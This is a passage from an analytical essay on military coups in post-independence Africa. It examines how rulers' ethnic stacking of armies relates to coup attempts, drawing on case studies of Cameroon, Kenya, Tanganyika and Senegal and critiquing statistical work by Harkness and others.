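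Semengue and other unit commanders converged on the capital and defeated the rebels, according to Africa Confidential, but the fighting lasted several days and drew in troops from as far away as Douala. Military Wiki's lowest estimate of the dead is 71. *Palace Guard Revolt in Cameroon 1984* reports at least 500 deaths, more than 1,000 arrests and 35 immediate executions.

Accounts differ on whether the transfer order caused the plot. The CIA reports that it triggered the coup attempt, and a later issue of Talking Drums also blames Biya's reorganisation of the guard. Military Wiki suggests that Biya gave the order because he had heard of a plot, and that it forced the plotters to move early. This is plausible, because SenePlus' *Le jour où Paul Biya a frôlé la chute*, which summarises reporting by the magazine Jeune Afrique, says that an aide warned him days beforehand. Biya flew his wife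 and son out of the capital the day before the revolt.

If the plot came before the order to move all the northerners, its leaders may have been acting for Ahidjo, and the order explains only their choice of date. But a few plotters needed several hundred followers, and the order gave ordinary guardsmen a reason to join. Harkness's *The Military and Autocratic Stability in Cameroon* (2020) describes the guardsmen as trying to stop Biya from rising to power. By then he had been president for seventeen months, and the guard had not rebelled when he took office, when its own posts were not yet under threat.

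Biya disbanded the guard and created another. He also gave the chiefs of staff the control over units that Ahidjo had denied them, and set up a defence council that southerners dominated. The CIA thought the army had become a potent political force by rescuing him, and gave him at least an even chance of lasting two more years. BTI, the Bertelsmann foundation's survey of governments, records his rule entering its 42nd year. Harkness finds that soldiers have never refused Biya's orders, whether they faced peaceful demonstrators or armed rebels. Lawfare lists Cameroon among the autocracies that ethnic armies keep in power by repressing dissent.

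### Kenya's parallel forces

Serving officers, many of them Kamba, were a potential threat to Kenyatta, and he began replacing them only after building his Kikuyu air force and paramilitary units. By the time Kamba officers had good reason to fear for their careers, he already had other armed men who could oppose them. Britain also helped by using its troops to put down the Lanet mutiny in 1964 and continuing to train Kenya's army afterwards.

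A parallel force lowers a coup's chance of success, but the first months of building one are risky because the recruits can't yet fight and everyone can see them training. Obote's paramilitary force did not prevent his overthrow in 1971. The British presence may have protected Kenyatta during the first months of building his own force.

In 1971 Kenya's government uncovered a coup plot. The chief of the defence staff, Joseph Ndolo, a Kamba, resigned after evidence at the plotters' trial implicated him. The plot never became an open attempt, so the usual coup counts omit it, but it involved a member of the group with the most to lose. Harkness writes that Kenyatta recruited new officers almost entirely from the Kikuyu. Kenyatta was more careful at the top, replacing Ndolo with another Kamba, Jackson Mulinge.

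Kenya's one open coup attempt came on 1 August 1982, four years after Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded Kenyatta. Harkness recounts that Moi had begun to dismantle Kenyatta's stacked forces by purging the high command. Luo and Kikuyu junior officers then seized Nairobi airport, the radio station and other public buildings. Loyal army units defeated them within hours.

Fear of exclusion explains the Kikuyu rebels better than the Luo ones. The revolt came from the air force, and its best-known leader, Hezekiah Ochuka, was a Luo senior private. Kenyatta had fallen out with the Luo leader Oginga Odinga in the 1960s, so Luo airmen had little inherited privilege to defend. They had a more recent political grievance, because two months before the revolt Moi had made Kenya a one-party state by law and blocked Odinga's plan for a new party.

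The air force that Kenyatta had created to check the army attacked his successor, Moi, and the army saved Moi. Similarly, in Cameroon, a guard loyal to one president was a danger to the next. Moi disbanded and rebuilt the air force and continued replacing Kenyatta's appointees with Kalenjin. Harkness adds that Kalenjin security officers later intimidated the opposition, stuffed ballot boxes and coordinated local ethnic violence.

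### Tanganyika starts again

In Tanganyika the old army was disarmed before President Julius Nyerere began to replace it. On 20 January 1964 soldiers at Colito barracks, outside Dar es Salaam, locked up their British officers and demanded better pay and African officers. The country's other battalion, at Tabora, joined them the next day. Nyerere went into hiding while his defence minister, Oscar Kambona, negotiated. On 25 January, at the government's request, British marines landed by helicopter and stormed the barracks. A few mutineers died and the rest soon surrendered.

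Nyerere then disbanded the army and recruited a new one, largely through the youth wing of the ruling party. This left the country without a working army for months. British troops filled the gap at first, and a Nigerian battalion took over in the spring. Foreign troops had in effect removed the transition period in which the old soldiers would have known they were losing their places and still had weapons to resist.

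Nyerere came from the Zanaki, who were far too few to fill an army, so he screened recruits by party rather than ethnic group. The case therefore supports Harkness's theory on timing but provides little evidence about ethnicity. The mutiny also helped Nyerere a great deal, because asking a foreign power to disarm a well-behaved army would have been much harder to justify. The army was small, with only about 2,000 men.

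Asking the former colonial power for help embarrassed a government that had led the campaign against colonial rule. After the mutiny it also arrested trade union leaders, dissolved the independent union federation and tied the army closely to the party, which in 1965 became the only legal one on the mainland. Plots still occurred, and in 1983 the government arrested soldiers for conspiring against it. But none led to an open coup attempt, and the new army was good enough to defeat Amin's in 1979.

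### Movements that arrived with an army

Movements that won power by fighting already had troops when they took office. In Angola and Mozambique, the Portuguese army went home and the guerrillas became the national army. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, the political scientists Meng and Paine study rebel regimes, governments that took power by winning a rebellion. Some had fought a colonial power or white minority rule, and others had defeated an African government in a civil war. Meng and Paine argue that rebel leaders had to give commanders real control to win battles, and that after years of fighting together, leaders and commanders could believe each other's promises to share power.

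The data cover authoritarian governments in Africa, with 2,352 country-years in the core sample. According to the study's online appendix, rebel regimes were about four to five percentage points less likely to break down in a given year than other authoritarian regimes. Combined with a second set of estimates, which compares odds, this implies annual risks of very roughly 1.5 percent for rebel regimes and 6 percent for the others. If those rates stayed constant, about 74 percent of rebel regimes would survive for twenty years, compared with 29 percent of the others. A rebel regime's odds of suffering a successful coup in any year were between a quarter and a third of those for other authoritarian regimes.

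Durable government might be easier in places where rebellions succeed. To check this, Meng and Paine use the share of each country's land that suited European farming. Settlers on good land resisted majority rule, and their resistance led to wars. All seven territories with the largest settler populations had a major liberation war, but only one of the 25 with the smallest did. Estimates that use land this way are more than twice as large as those that don't.

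The method assumes that farmland affected later governments only through these wars. Settler colonies also tended to have more railways, roads and police, which could help any government survive. Meng and Paine calculate that such other factors would have to account for about 30 percent of the land's effect before the result lost significance at the 5 percent level. That share could be plausible if colonial infrastructure mattered a great deal.

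The evidence here does not favour the idea that a shared outside enemy kept the commanders loyal, although McMahon and Slantchev's argument about grave threats would suggest it. Eleven rebel regimes faced a major armed challenger within five years of taking power and ten did not, but both groups were less likely to break down than other regimes, by similar amounts. In Angola the challenger badly weakened the government, and in Chad rebels overthrew Hissène Habré in 1990.

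Sharing power with a commander can also end in a coup. Houari Boumediene, a colonel who had been chief of staff of Algeria's liberation army, became minister of defence in 1962 and overthrew President Ben Bella in 1965. João Bernardo Vieira, a guerrilla commander in Guinea-Bissau, held the same post from 1974 to 1978 and seized power in 1980. Both coups came from inside the victorious movement, so the theory about officers left over from an old army cannot explain them.

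Not every rebel regime replaced the old army. Zimbabwe merged two guerrilla armies with what remained of the Rhodesian forces, and Burundi's first two defence ministers after 2005 had been senior officers in the army that the rebels fought. Comparing regimes that kept old officers with those that did not would test whether replacing them helps prevent coups beyond the effect of power sharing, but the test would be weak because there are only 21 rebel regimes. Meng and Paine count successful coups rather than attempts, so their results could reflect better defences as well as fewer attempts.

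### Senegal's balanced army

Senegal's first president, Léopold Senghor, did not try to build an ethnic army. He was a Catholic from the Serer minority in a mostly Muslim country whose largest ethnic group was the Wolof, so he had as much reason as other rulers to worry about who commanded the troops. Harkness attributes Senegal's stability to Senghor's ethnic balancing of the army and to a longer history of inclusion, according to a 2021 review of Harkness's book, *Mocheregwa on Harkness, 'When Soldiers Rebel'*. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Advancing Military Professionalism in Africa* finds that the country has never had a coup.

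Senegal came closest to a coup in December 1962, when the prime minister, Mamadou Dia, sent gendarmes to parliament to prevent a vote of no confidence. Paratroopers sided with President Senghor, and a court later imprisoned Dia for attempting a coup. The soldiers had to choose between two civilians, and there is no sign that ethnicity decided their choice.

France kept troops in Dakar until 2025, so Senegal had a foreign garrison as well as a balanced army. Harkness pairs Senegal with Ghana, where Kwame Nkrumah also tried to build a diverse army, but soldiers overthrew him in 1966 after he had built up a rival presidential guard. Balanced recruitment was therefore not enough by itself to prevent a coup. Nor did it prevent civil conflict in Senegal, where separatists in the southern region of Casamance took up arms in 1982. It also has a disadvantage for the ruler, because an army without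 ethnic ties to him has less reason to keep him in office. Two sitting Senegalese presidents lost elections, in 2000 and 2012, and left office.

### Conditions that recur

| Case | Serving officers to displace | Outside protector | New force ready before the change | First open coup attempt by soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | Almost none | France | Not needed | 1984 |
| Kenya | Many | Britain | Yes | 1982 |
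| Tanganyika | None after British troops disarmed the army | Britain, then Nigeria | No | None |
| Rebel regimes | Usually few | Varied | Yes | Varied, with Algeria in 1965 among the earliest |
| Senegal | Ruler did not try to displace them | France | Not needed | None |

All four of the countries examined individually had an outside protector, but protection was also common in countries that had coups. If 70 percent of all new African states had a protector, about three of any four would have one even if protectors made no difference. French troops were in Congo-Brazzaville when its president fell in 1963, and they did not save him. In Gabon the next year, French paratroopers restored the president within two days. Officers therefore had to guess whether a protector would act, and a garrison known to be reluctant to intervene would have deterred few of them.

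Togo and the Congo had almost no officers to displace, but both still had coups. Togo's president died in one, and in the Congo, Joseph Mobutu seized power less than three months after independence, soon after the new government had made him chief of staff. Having few officers to displace removes one motive for a coup, but pay, ambition and political crisis can still lead to one.

The conditions also overlap too much in these cases to separate their effects. Cameroon and Senegal each had French protection and no officers to displace, so neither case shows which condition prevented a coup. Kenya had both a protector and a parallel force. Isolating the effect of the parallel force would require a country much like Kenya whose ruler built one without foreign help. Obote's Uganda is the nearest candidate, but it differed from Kenya in many other ways.

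If researchers choose countries because they avoided an early coup, any habit their rulers shared will look protective. Mocheregwa admires Harkness's book but regrets its narrow choice of case studies and would have liked a fuller treatment of Uganda. More cases would help only if researchers chose them by how the ruler treated the army, before checking whether a coup followed.

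## Coup counts across 43 countries after independence

Case histories can show that particular officers feared a purge, but finding out how often restacking ends in a coup requires counting coups across many countries, including those that had none. Political scientists have done such counts since the 1970s, but for decades their results on ethnicity conflicted. In *The ethnic army and the state*, Harkness (2016) attributes the conflicting results to what the studies measured. Nearly all of them used the ethnic makeup of the population, which was quite different from that of the armies whose officers carried out coups.

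### Diversity and dominance

In *The Predictability of Coups d'etat*, Jackman (1978) scored 30 African states from 1960, or from independence if that came later, to 1975. Each country received five points for each successful coup, three for each failed one and one for each plot that the government announced. After adjustment for literacy and the share of workers outside farming, countries whose largest ethnic group made up at least 44 percent of the population scored about 11.7 points higher than the rest, roughly the equivalent of two successful coups and a plot. Many scholars at the time had expected ethnically fragmented countries to be the less stable ones.

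Jackman chose the 44 percent line because it fitted the data better than other dividing lines, and choosing a cutoff this way tends to exaggerate the result. The effect was much less certain when the size of the largest group was measured as a continuous percentage. The full model, which adds party strength and voter turnout, accounts for over four-fifths of the variation in scores, but a model that estimates eight numbers from 29 countries can easily fit the data closely.

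Kposowa and Jenkins (1993), in *The Structural Sources of Military Coups in Postcolonial Africa, 1957-1984*, looked separately at plots, failed attempts and successful seizures, and compared the years just after independence with the 1970s. They found that ethnic antagonism was a major source of coups. They attributed this antagonism to cultural plurality and political competition, so diversity was again a contributing factor.

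In *Coup Traps* (2005), the economists Collier and Hoeffler used a list of African coups and plots since 1960, which included 82 successful coups, 109 failed ones and 145 plots that went no further. Since one country could have five such events in a year, they divided each year into five 73-day periods and estimated the risk of a plot in each. Countries where one ethnic group made up between 45 and 90 percent of the population faced a somewhat higher risk, and the risk in other countries was about 13 percent lower. Fragmentation had no detectable effect.

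Even the effect of dominance was distinguishable from zero only for plots, not for attempted or successful coups, and it weakened when Collier and Hoeffler counted by the year instead of in 73-day periods. Plots are also the least reliable of the three measures, because the government is usually the only source for a plot it foiled. A ruler from a dominant group who wanted to remove other officers could have invented some of the plots.

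Collier and Hoeffler's explanation for why fragmentation showed no effect is close to Harkness's. They suggested that African armies recruited selectively, so divisions in society need not carry over into the army. The Kamba, for example, were heavily over-represented among Kenya's colonial soldiers.

### How Harkness counted

Harkness coded 43 African countries on whether the officer corps at independence was ethnically matched or unmatched to the ruler, and on whether the ruler then built the army's loyalty on shared ethnicity ("ethnic") or did not ("inclusive"). The outcome is the number of coup attempts, successful or failed, in each country's first 20 years of independence. The count excludes plots that never became open attempts, which makes it less dependent on governments' accusations.

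No existing data set recorded who commanded African armies around 1960, so Harkness assembled the information from published histories and from archives in Africa, Europe and the United States. Harkness recalls that the head archivist in Dakar first answered "C'est impossible", because nobody had ever organised or catalogued the military files, but then helped to look for duplicates among the civilian papers. Many of the rulers' decisions had also been secret or controversial at the time, and the people involved had reasons to hide or distort what they had done.

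The two codings divide the countries into four groups.

| Ruler's choice | Officer corps at independence | Countries | Average coup attempts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Matched | 6 | 0.50 |
| Ethnic | Matched | 11 | 0.91 |
| Inclusive | Unmatched | 14 | 1.07 |
| Ethnic | Unmatched | 12 | 3.91 |

Multiplying each average by its number of countries gives about 47 attempts in the twelve countries of the bottom row and 28 in the other 31. Those 31 average about 0.90 attempts each, and 3.91 divided by 0.90 is 4.3. This is the source of the claim that restacking goes with four times as many coup attempts. Harkness (2018) puts the ratio at nearly four in *Statistical Tests*, a chapter of *When Soldiers Rebel*. Mocheregwa writes "three times more" in a review, which literally means four times as many.

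The gap appears only where rulers both inherited an unmatched officer corps and built ethnic armies. Rulers who met only one of these conditions had few coup attempts. The eleven rulers in the second row built ethnic armies on a matched officer corps and averaged fewer than one attempt, which an explanation based on ethnic favouritism alone would not predict.

Harkness and Lindemann disagree about the risk of a coup when a ruler keeps a rival group's officers. The third row's average of 1.07 favours Harkness, who expects a lower risk than Lindemann does. But the unmatched class mixes armies that a rival group controlled with armies in which no group dominated, and Lindemann would expect the latter to be safe under a balanced government. Separate averages for the two kinds of army would be a fairer test.

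### The regression and its margin of error

Comparing averages doesn't account for other differences between countries or for chance, so Harkness also fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts of events that come in bunches. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that events are independent and occur at a steady rate, which makes the variance of the counts equal to their mean. The negative binomial allows a larger variance, which suits coups because some countries have none in 20 years and others have six or seven. In a group averaging 3.9 attempts, about 2 percent of countries would have none under a Poisson model, compared with about 11 percent under a negative binomial with moderate bunching (a variance equal to the mean plus half its square).

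Countries that built ethnic armies on an unmatched officer corps had about 6.5 times as many coup attempts as the baseline group, with which the model compares the others. The model estimates logarithms, so this ratio comes from raising e to the power of the coefficient, 1.87. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.64 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 3.12, which corresponds to ratios of roughly 1.9 to 23.

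There is fairly good evidence of an association but poor evidence of its size. The interval runs from slightly under double to 23 times, which is about as wide as one should expect with 43 countries and about 75 attempts.

The ratio of 6.5 is larger than four because it uses only the six inclusive, matched countries for comparison, and no other group has an average low enough to produce such a large ratio. Those six countries had three coup attempts between them. Two more would have lowered the ratio before adjustment from 7.8 to 4.7. The comparison with all 31 other countries is less sensitive to a few chance events, so "about four times" is the better figure to remember.

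Coups can bunch because some countries have a permanent weakness that makes them more prone to coups, or because each coup makes another more likely, creating a coup trap. Both processes can produce exactly the same distribution of totals, so a negative binomial regression also cannot distinguish between them.

### Fear of a coup as the cause

A ruler who expects a coup has a reason to surround himself with co-ethnics. If rulers stacked their armies mainly where officers were already restless, that restlessness could explain both the stacking and the coups. Roessler's work gives this objection some weight, because he argues that rulers use ethnic exclusion in response to fear of rivals inside the government.

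Harkness replies that decolonization allows a "relatively clean test" because countries across the continent went through a similar shock before purges and coups inside their armies had begun to provoke one another. This is persuasive about the officer corps that a ruler inherited, since colonial recruiters had largely settled its makeup years earlier for their own reasons, but less so about the ruler's decision whether to change it. The fourteen rulers who inherited unmatched officers and left them alone may have done so because those officers seemed loyal, and the twelve who did not may have heard reports that alarmed them.

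Harkness checked one likely source of fear, ethnic violence before independence. If such violence had both pushed rulers towards ethnic armies and made coups likely, it should be positively correlated with ethnic armies. The correlation was weak and negative, at −0.14. With only 43 countries, however, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and +0.2 could easily produce that result. Earlier violence is also an imperfect measure of what presidents feared, since Olympio's death in Togo in 1963 must have frightened rulers in countries with no history of ethnic killing.

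Rulers who feared a coup may also have held back from restacking, as Sudduth argues in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*. If that was true of Africa after independence, the rulers who restacked were mostly those who felt safe enough to do so. Reverse causation would then hide part of the effect of restacking, and the true ratio would be higher than the one in the data. Roessler and Sudduth cannot both be right about the same rulers at the same moment, and a 20-year total cannot show which of them was right at any given time.

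### One coup or many

A second timing problem is that the totals start at independence, regardless of when the ruler began to change the army. Albert Margai came to power in Sierra Leone three years after independence. If there had been a coup attempt against his half-brother Milton in 1962, it would have counted as evidence about Albert's recruiting.

Repeat attempts are a larger problem. The restacking group had 47 attempts in twelve countries, so at least 35 of them, about three-quarters, followed an earlier attempt in the same country. Harkness's theory predicts these counter-coups, and in that sense they belong in the count, but the claim that restacking triggers coups is about the first attempt in each country.

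Two very different histories would produce the same averages. Suppose that all twelve restacking countries had at least one coup attempt, and that an attempt led to others at the same rate everywhere. Then about 7 of the 28 attempts in the other 31 countries were first attempts, so only 23 percent of those countries had any, compared with 100 percent of the restacking countries. Suppose instead that every attempt outside the restacking group was its country's first. Then 28 of the 31 countries, or 90 percent, had one, and restacking would have had little effect on whether a country had an attempt, only on how long attempts continued.

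The second history is false as stated, because Ghana, whose ruler tried to build a diverse army, had a series of coups. Only the dates of first attempts can show how far it is from the truth. Repetition probably inflates the totals. In Collier and Hoeffler's results, doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk of another by about 63 percent, a far larger effect than any economic or ethnic variable they tested.

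Totals also don't distinguish between motives. In Sierra Leone in 1968, sergeants mutinied over pay and locked up officers of every group, and their mutiny counts the same as a coup attempt by officers trying to avoid a purge. Uganda had at least eight attempts, counting Amin's coup and the seven or more against him. The last came eleven years after Obote's purge of the Baganda, and by then Amin had restacked the army himself. A national total attributes all these attempts to a single choice, while a yearly analysis could attribute each one to the ruler whose appointments came before it.

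### The coding rules

Some countries count as matched because they had no officer corps at independence. For at least a few years, these countries also had few people who could lead a coup for any reason, so their new and tiny armies may explain some of the matched groups' lower coup counts. Comparing the twelve restackers only with matched countries that already had a working officer corps would remove this effect, but it would make the sample even smaller.

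Another rule counts the creation of a co-ethnic guard as an ethnic choice, even if the ruler left the regular army alone. Officers may well have found such a guard as alarming as a purge, but raising a few hundred bodyguards from the ruler's home district was much less drastic than removing all other ethnic groups from the academy. The average of 3.91 therefore covers a wider set of actions than restacking. It understates the danger of replacing officers if the guards were harmless, and overstates it if they provoked most of the attempts.

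Whether a country had a coup may also have affected how it was coded. Historians and diplomats trying to explain coups wrote a great deal about the ethnicity of officers in the countries where they happened. They wrote less about it where the army never attempted a coup. A researcher who studied both groups of countries with equal care could still find more evidence of ethnic favouritism in those that had coups, and the resulting errors would all favour the theory.

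The sample of 43 countries leaves out ten others. The table below shows how much including them, or correcting coding mistakes, could change the ratio of 4.3. The errors are hypothetical, and most are deliberately severe.

| Change to the data | Average, restacking countries | Average, others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| One restacking country with eight attempts drops out | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
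| All ten missing countries restacked and had no attempts | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| All ten belong with the others and had four attempts each | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Three countries with six attempts each did not really restack | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| The ten quiet restackers and the three coding errors together | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

No single error in the table removes the gap, and the result does not depend on one turbulent country like Uganda. Two serious errors in the same direction, as in the bottom row, nearly remove it. That combination is unlikely, but it would occur if researchers overlooked peaceful restacking and too readily saw restacking behind coups.

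### Wealth and the colonial power

Poverty is unlikely to explain much of the gap in coup risk between the restacking countries and the others. Poor countries have more coups, and poverty might also have made army posts more valuable to a ruler's supporters. But in Collier and Hoeffler's core model, doubling income per head lowers the risk of a plot by about 14 percent. At that rate, the restacking countries would have to be several hundred times poorer than the others to have four times the risk. Income seems to have a stronger effect on actual attempts, but even if it were twice as strong, the restacking countries would still have to be about twenty times poorer.

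The former colonial power is a more plausible confounder. Because their national armies were so new, former French colonies were more likely to have almost no officer corps and to count as matched. Many also kept a French garrison. Mehrl and Choulis, in *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing*, note that France had created paramilitary units throughout its colonies, and argue that its former colonies were especially likely to keep dividing their forces so that no one unit could easily take power. The 2016 regression does not adjust for the colonial power. Harkness's book compares rulers' choices by former empire and by how far ethnicity had entered politics before independence.

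Dahomey, a former French colony, had the highest score of the 30 countries in Jackman's index, at 46 points against an average of 14, so French rule did not guarantee peace. A hypothetical example illustrates how much a background factor such as the colonial ruler could explain. Suppose that British or Belgian rule tripled the number of coup attempts, and that 80 percent of the restacking countries had been under it, compared with 30 percent of the others. The restackers would then have 1.6 times as many attempts as the others even if restacking had no effect. Dividing the observed ratio of 4.3 by 1.6 leaves about 2.7. To explain the whole gap by itself, a background factor would have to multiply coup attempts more than fourfold and be present in nearly all the restacking countries and almost none of the others.

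### Rival studies

The 2016 article and *When Soldiers Rebel* also analyse elections and successions, where a new leader inherits a predecessor's ethnic army. Work published around the same time as the book examined other possible causes of African coups.

*Rethinking Coup Risk* (2018) finds that policies favourable to rural elites are associated with a lower risk of a coup in sub-Saharan Africa, and that the correlation holds up under different tests. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how soon a coup occurs given a government's current policies, and so captures timing that a 20-year total omits. The result need not conflict with Harkness's. Ahidjo kept both a stacked guard and allies among northern notables, and a ruler with strong provincial allies may have less need to restack the army. If so, some of the apparent benefit of leaving officers alone could come from having such allies.

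The closest rival explanation is economic inequality between ethnic groups. Houle and Bodea (2017), in *Ethnic inequality and coups in sub-Saharan Africa*, note that the plotters of an ethnic coup have to mobilise their co-ethnics. They argue that this is easier where incomes and wealth differ greatly between groups but little within them, because group members then have more in common with one another and less with outsiders. Harkness places their article among the studies in which inequality between groups does predict political violence, including coups.

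Harkness's objection that inequality changes too slowly works well against explanations of when a rebellion happens, but it does not help much with the 43-country comparison. Inequality that lasts for decades could explain why some countries had more coup attempts than others over a twenty-year period. Inequality could also have affected which armies were coded as unmatched. British recruiters took soldiers from poor regions, while the politicians who won elections often came from richer ones, so an unmatched army may be a sign of large economic gaps between a country's peoples.

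The fourteen inclusive countries with unmatched officers are the best evidence that inequality was not the main cause of coup attempts. If it had been, these countries should have had many attempts too, but they averaged about one in 20 years. This argument assumes that they were as unequal as the twelve restackers. Measures of ethnic inequality for both groups, compared with the date of each ruler's first ethnic appointments, would test that assumption.

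## How long stacked armies protect a ruler, and what happens at a handover

*The Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset* (Harkness 2022) records, leader by leader from independence to 2018, the practice of filling an army with co-ethnics. The comparison of 43 countries does not show how individual rulers fared once they had done this. The dataset includes North Africa and the island states, and covers 95.7 percent of leaders and 98.3 percent of country-years.

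About a third of leaders stacked their security forces. The University of St Andrews' research summary *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021) gives the share as 32.1 percent, and an ADF article gives it as 33.3 percent. In 89 percent of cases, the leader relied on his broad ethnic group. Some leaders also, or instead, favoured men from their home region (39.6 percent) or from a smaller group within their own people (15.1 percent).

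Leaders who stacked stayed in power much longer on average.

| What the leader did | Average rule in months | In years |
|---|---|---|
| Did not stack | 71.5 | 6.0 |
| Stacked only the regular military | 111.2 | 9.3 |
| Created and personally controlled a co-ethnic paramilitary unit | 147.7 | 12.3 |
| Stacked the military's highest ranks only | 132.1 | 11.0 |
| Stacked the whole officer corps | 111.1 | 9.3 |
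| Stacked down to the ordinary soldiers | 97.0 | 8.1 |

### Longer rule and more coup attempts

These averages are compatible with the fourfold difference in coup attempts, because restacking can make a coup more likely for a few years and less likely afterwards. Suppose a ruler who restacks has a 30 percent chance of losing power in each of the first three years, while the old officers can still fight, and a 5 percent chance in each later year. A ruler who leaves the army alone has a 15 percent chance every year. About 66 percent of the restackers would lose power within three years, compared with 39 percent of the others. Yet the restackers would rule for about nine years on average and the others for just under seven, because restackers who lasted beyond the first three years would tend to stay in power much longer.

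Many leaders who stacked their armies never faced that early danger. In eleven of the 43 countries, rulers who built ethnic armies had inherited an officer corps that already matched their ethnicity, so they had few officers to remove. An average for all leaders who stacked their armies combines these rulers with those who had to displace officers.

Coup attempts and time in power are also different outcomes. Amin, for example, faced repeated attempts but stayed in power longer than the average leader who did not stack the army. Stacking may have provoked coups that his stacked forces then defeated.

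### Surviving long enough to stack

Leaders who stacked their armies would show longer average time in power even if stacking gave no protection. Filling an officer corps with co-ethnics takes years, so a president who loses power in his first year is likely to be recorded as not having stacked, even if he planned to.

Suppose all rulers face the same constant risk of losing power and last 80 months on average, whatever they do to the army. Half of them try to stack it, which takes four years. About 55 percent of that half survive the four years and then rule for another 80 months on average, or 128 in total. The rest fall before they finish and are counted with the leaders who never tried, and this combined group averages about 62 months. Leaders who finished stacking would appear to rule about twice as long as everyone else, even though stacking had no effect.

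The real gap between leaders who stacked only the military and those who did not stack is smaller than the gap in this example. How much of the real gap comes from the same bias depends on how soon historians can recognise stacking. The bias is small if a leader needs only six months to recruit a guard from his home district, but it could be large if he needs ten years to change an officer corps. A fairer comparison would follow rulers year by year and count each one as a stacker only from the date he began stacking.

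The groups also differ because, according to the University of St Andrews, leaders of more consolidated electoral democracies hardly ever stack their armies. These leaders leave office when they lose a vote or reach a term limit, and a president limited to two five-year terms cannot rule for more than 120 months. Part of the low average time in office for leaders who did not stack therefore comes from normal democratic turnover, not from how well the army protected them.

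Leaders who relied on a group within their own people stayed in power longest, at an average of 186.1 months. They are a small share of the leaders who stacked their armies, so a few very long presidencies could account for much of that average. For example, in a group of fifteen leaders with the same average, leaving out one who had ruled for 40 years would lower it to about 165 months.

### Which ranks to stack

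The time needed for stacking cannot explain why average time in power differed with the ranks a leader stacked. Changing the whole army takes longer than changing a few generals. If the averages only reflected who survived long enough to finish, leaders who stacked every rank should have ruled longest, but they had the shortest average of the three groups.

One possible reason is that stacking only the top threatens fewer people. A captain from another group can keep his commission and still hope to become a colonel. Harkness, quoted by ADF, describes armies in which leaders choose only the highest officers by ethnic loyalty and deliberately keep the lower ranks inclusive. Harkness also suggests that excluding whole groups from the army could lead to protests, riots or insurgency. But causation could run the other way, since a ruler who is losing a war, or who trusts hardly anyone, may stack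 every rank because he is already in danger.

Sudan offers some support for this second explanation. Allen (2019), in *Unpacking Ethnic Stacking*, examines the long rule of Omar al-Bashir, an army officer who seized power in 1989 in a coup planned by an Islamist party. Bashir gave the most sensitive commands to Arabs from three peoples of the Nile valley north of Khartoum, who made up about 5 percent of the population. Up to 60 percent of ordinary soldiers at one time came from western regions such as Darfur, which supplied few officers.

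Allen argues that stacking the senior officer ranks guarded against coups, while stacking the lower ranks, and above all the militias, was a method of war and repression. Sudan's conscript forces were expensive and had failed to defeat rebels in the south and in Darfur, so the government armed cheaper militias, most of them Arab, which attacked civilians from other groups. The resulting wars also kept people in the outlying regions from challenging Bashir in the capital. On this account, stacking the lower ranks was partly a response to military failure, and a short average time in power among leaders who did it could be due to the wars they were fighting.

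Bashir also purged the officer corps without losing power. In his first five years he forced out as much as a third of it, mainly officers outside the Islamist party, and in April 1990 his government executed 28 officers after an alleged plot. Under Harkness's theory, this would be a dangerous time, and several more plots did follow, but none seems to have got much beyond planning. Allen attributes this to the fear that the purges created and to the Islamists' presence throughout the army. Bashir also had less to change than Obote or Margai, because northern Arabs had dominated the officer corps since colonial times.

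Allen chose Sudan as an extreme case, so Sudan is better for suggesting how stacking works than for estimating how often it succeeds. Even there, the protection failed in April 2019, when Bashir's own generals removed him after months of mass protest.

### When power passes to another group

A co-ethnic army may protect the ruler who built it, but a successor from another ethnic group inherits officers chosen for their loyalty to that ruler. These officers can expect the new ruler to replace them, much as colonial-era officers could at independence. Harkness's 2016 article tests whether this leads to coups by checking for coup attempts within four years of constitutional handovers, through either elections or lawful succession.

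| Power passed to another ethnic group | Army already stacked | Handovers | Followed by a coup attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Yes | No | 22 | 5 (22.7%) |
| No | Yes | 12 | 2 (16.7%) |
| No | No | 15 | 0 (0%) |

A stacked army combined with a change of group was far more dangerous than either condition alone. The 22.7 percent for a change of group and the 16.7 percent for a stacked army add up to 39.4 percent, about half the rate when both were present. In the twelve handovers within the same group, the armies were also stacked, but most of them accepted the new ruler, so stacking alone does not make officers rebel.

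Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 75 and 16.7 percent, even though the handovers are not fully independent of one another. One country can have several handovers, and an earlier coup can make the next more likely. If the handovers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 500 times.

The last row is a problem for the logit model that Harkness fitted to these cases, which estimates how each condition changes the logarithm of the odds of an attempt. In the first row the odds are 15 to 5, or 3, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. In the last row the odds are zero, which has no finite logarithm. When that row is the baseline, the fitting software keeps lowering its estimate until a stopping rule ends the search.

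If the search ends at −18, the coefficient separating the two rows must be 19.1 for the first row's estimate to equal 1.1. That corresponds to odds nearly 200 million times as high. Another stopping rule would give a different and equally meaningless number. If one of the fifteen quiet handovers had led to a coup attempt, the odds ratio would have been 42, and with two attempts, about 20. The coefficients therefore show the direction of the effect but not its size.

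The model's predicted probabilities are more reliable than its individual estimates, because the huge negative and positive estimates cancel out when added together. For a stacked army under a ruler from another group, Harkness reports predicted probabilities of 66 and 89 percent for a coup attempt. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the observed rate of 75 percent runs from about 51 to 91 percent, which includes both predictions. The data support the claim that a coup attempt was more likely than not, but not a much more precise estimate.

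As in the 43-country count, coding errors could have widened the gap. If three of the fifteen armies that rebelled in the first row were not really stacked, they would belong in the second row, and the rates would be 71 and 32 percent, still a large difference.

The motives behind the attempts are less clear, because the table does not show whether the new ruler had started to replace anyone. The new presidents had done so before the revolts in Cameroon in 1984 and Kenya in 1982, though the Kenyan revolt came only three weeks before the four years ended. Elsewhere, officers may simply have wanted a president from their own group, whether or not their posts were in danger.

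### Niger in 2023

Africa had eleven successful coups in nine countries between 2020 and 2025, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Tackling democratic subversions is the pathway to preventing coups in Africa*. Niger's July 2023 coup comes closest to the handover pattern.

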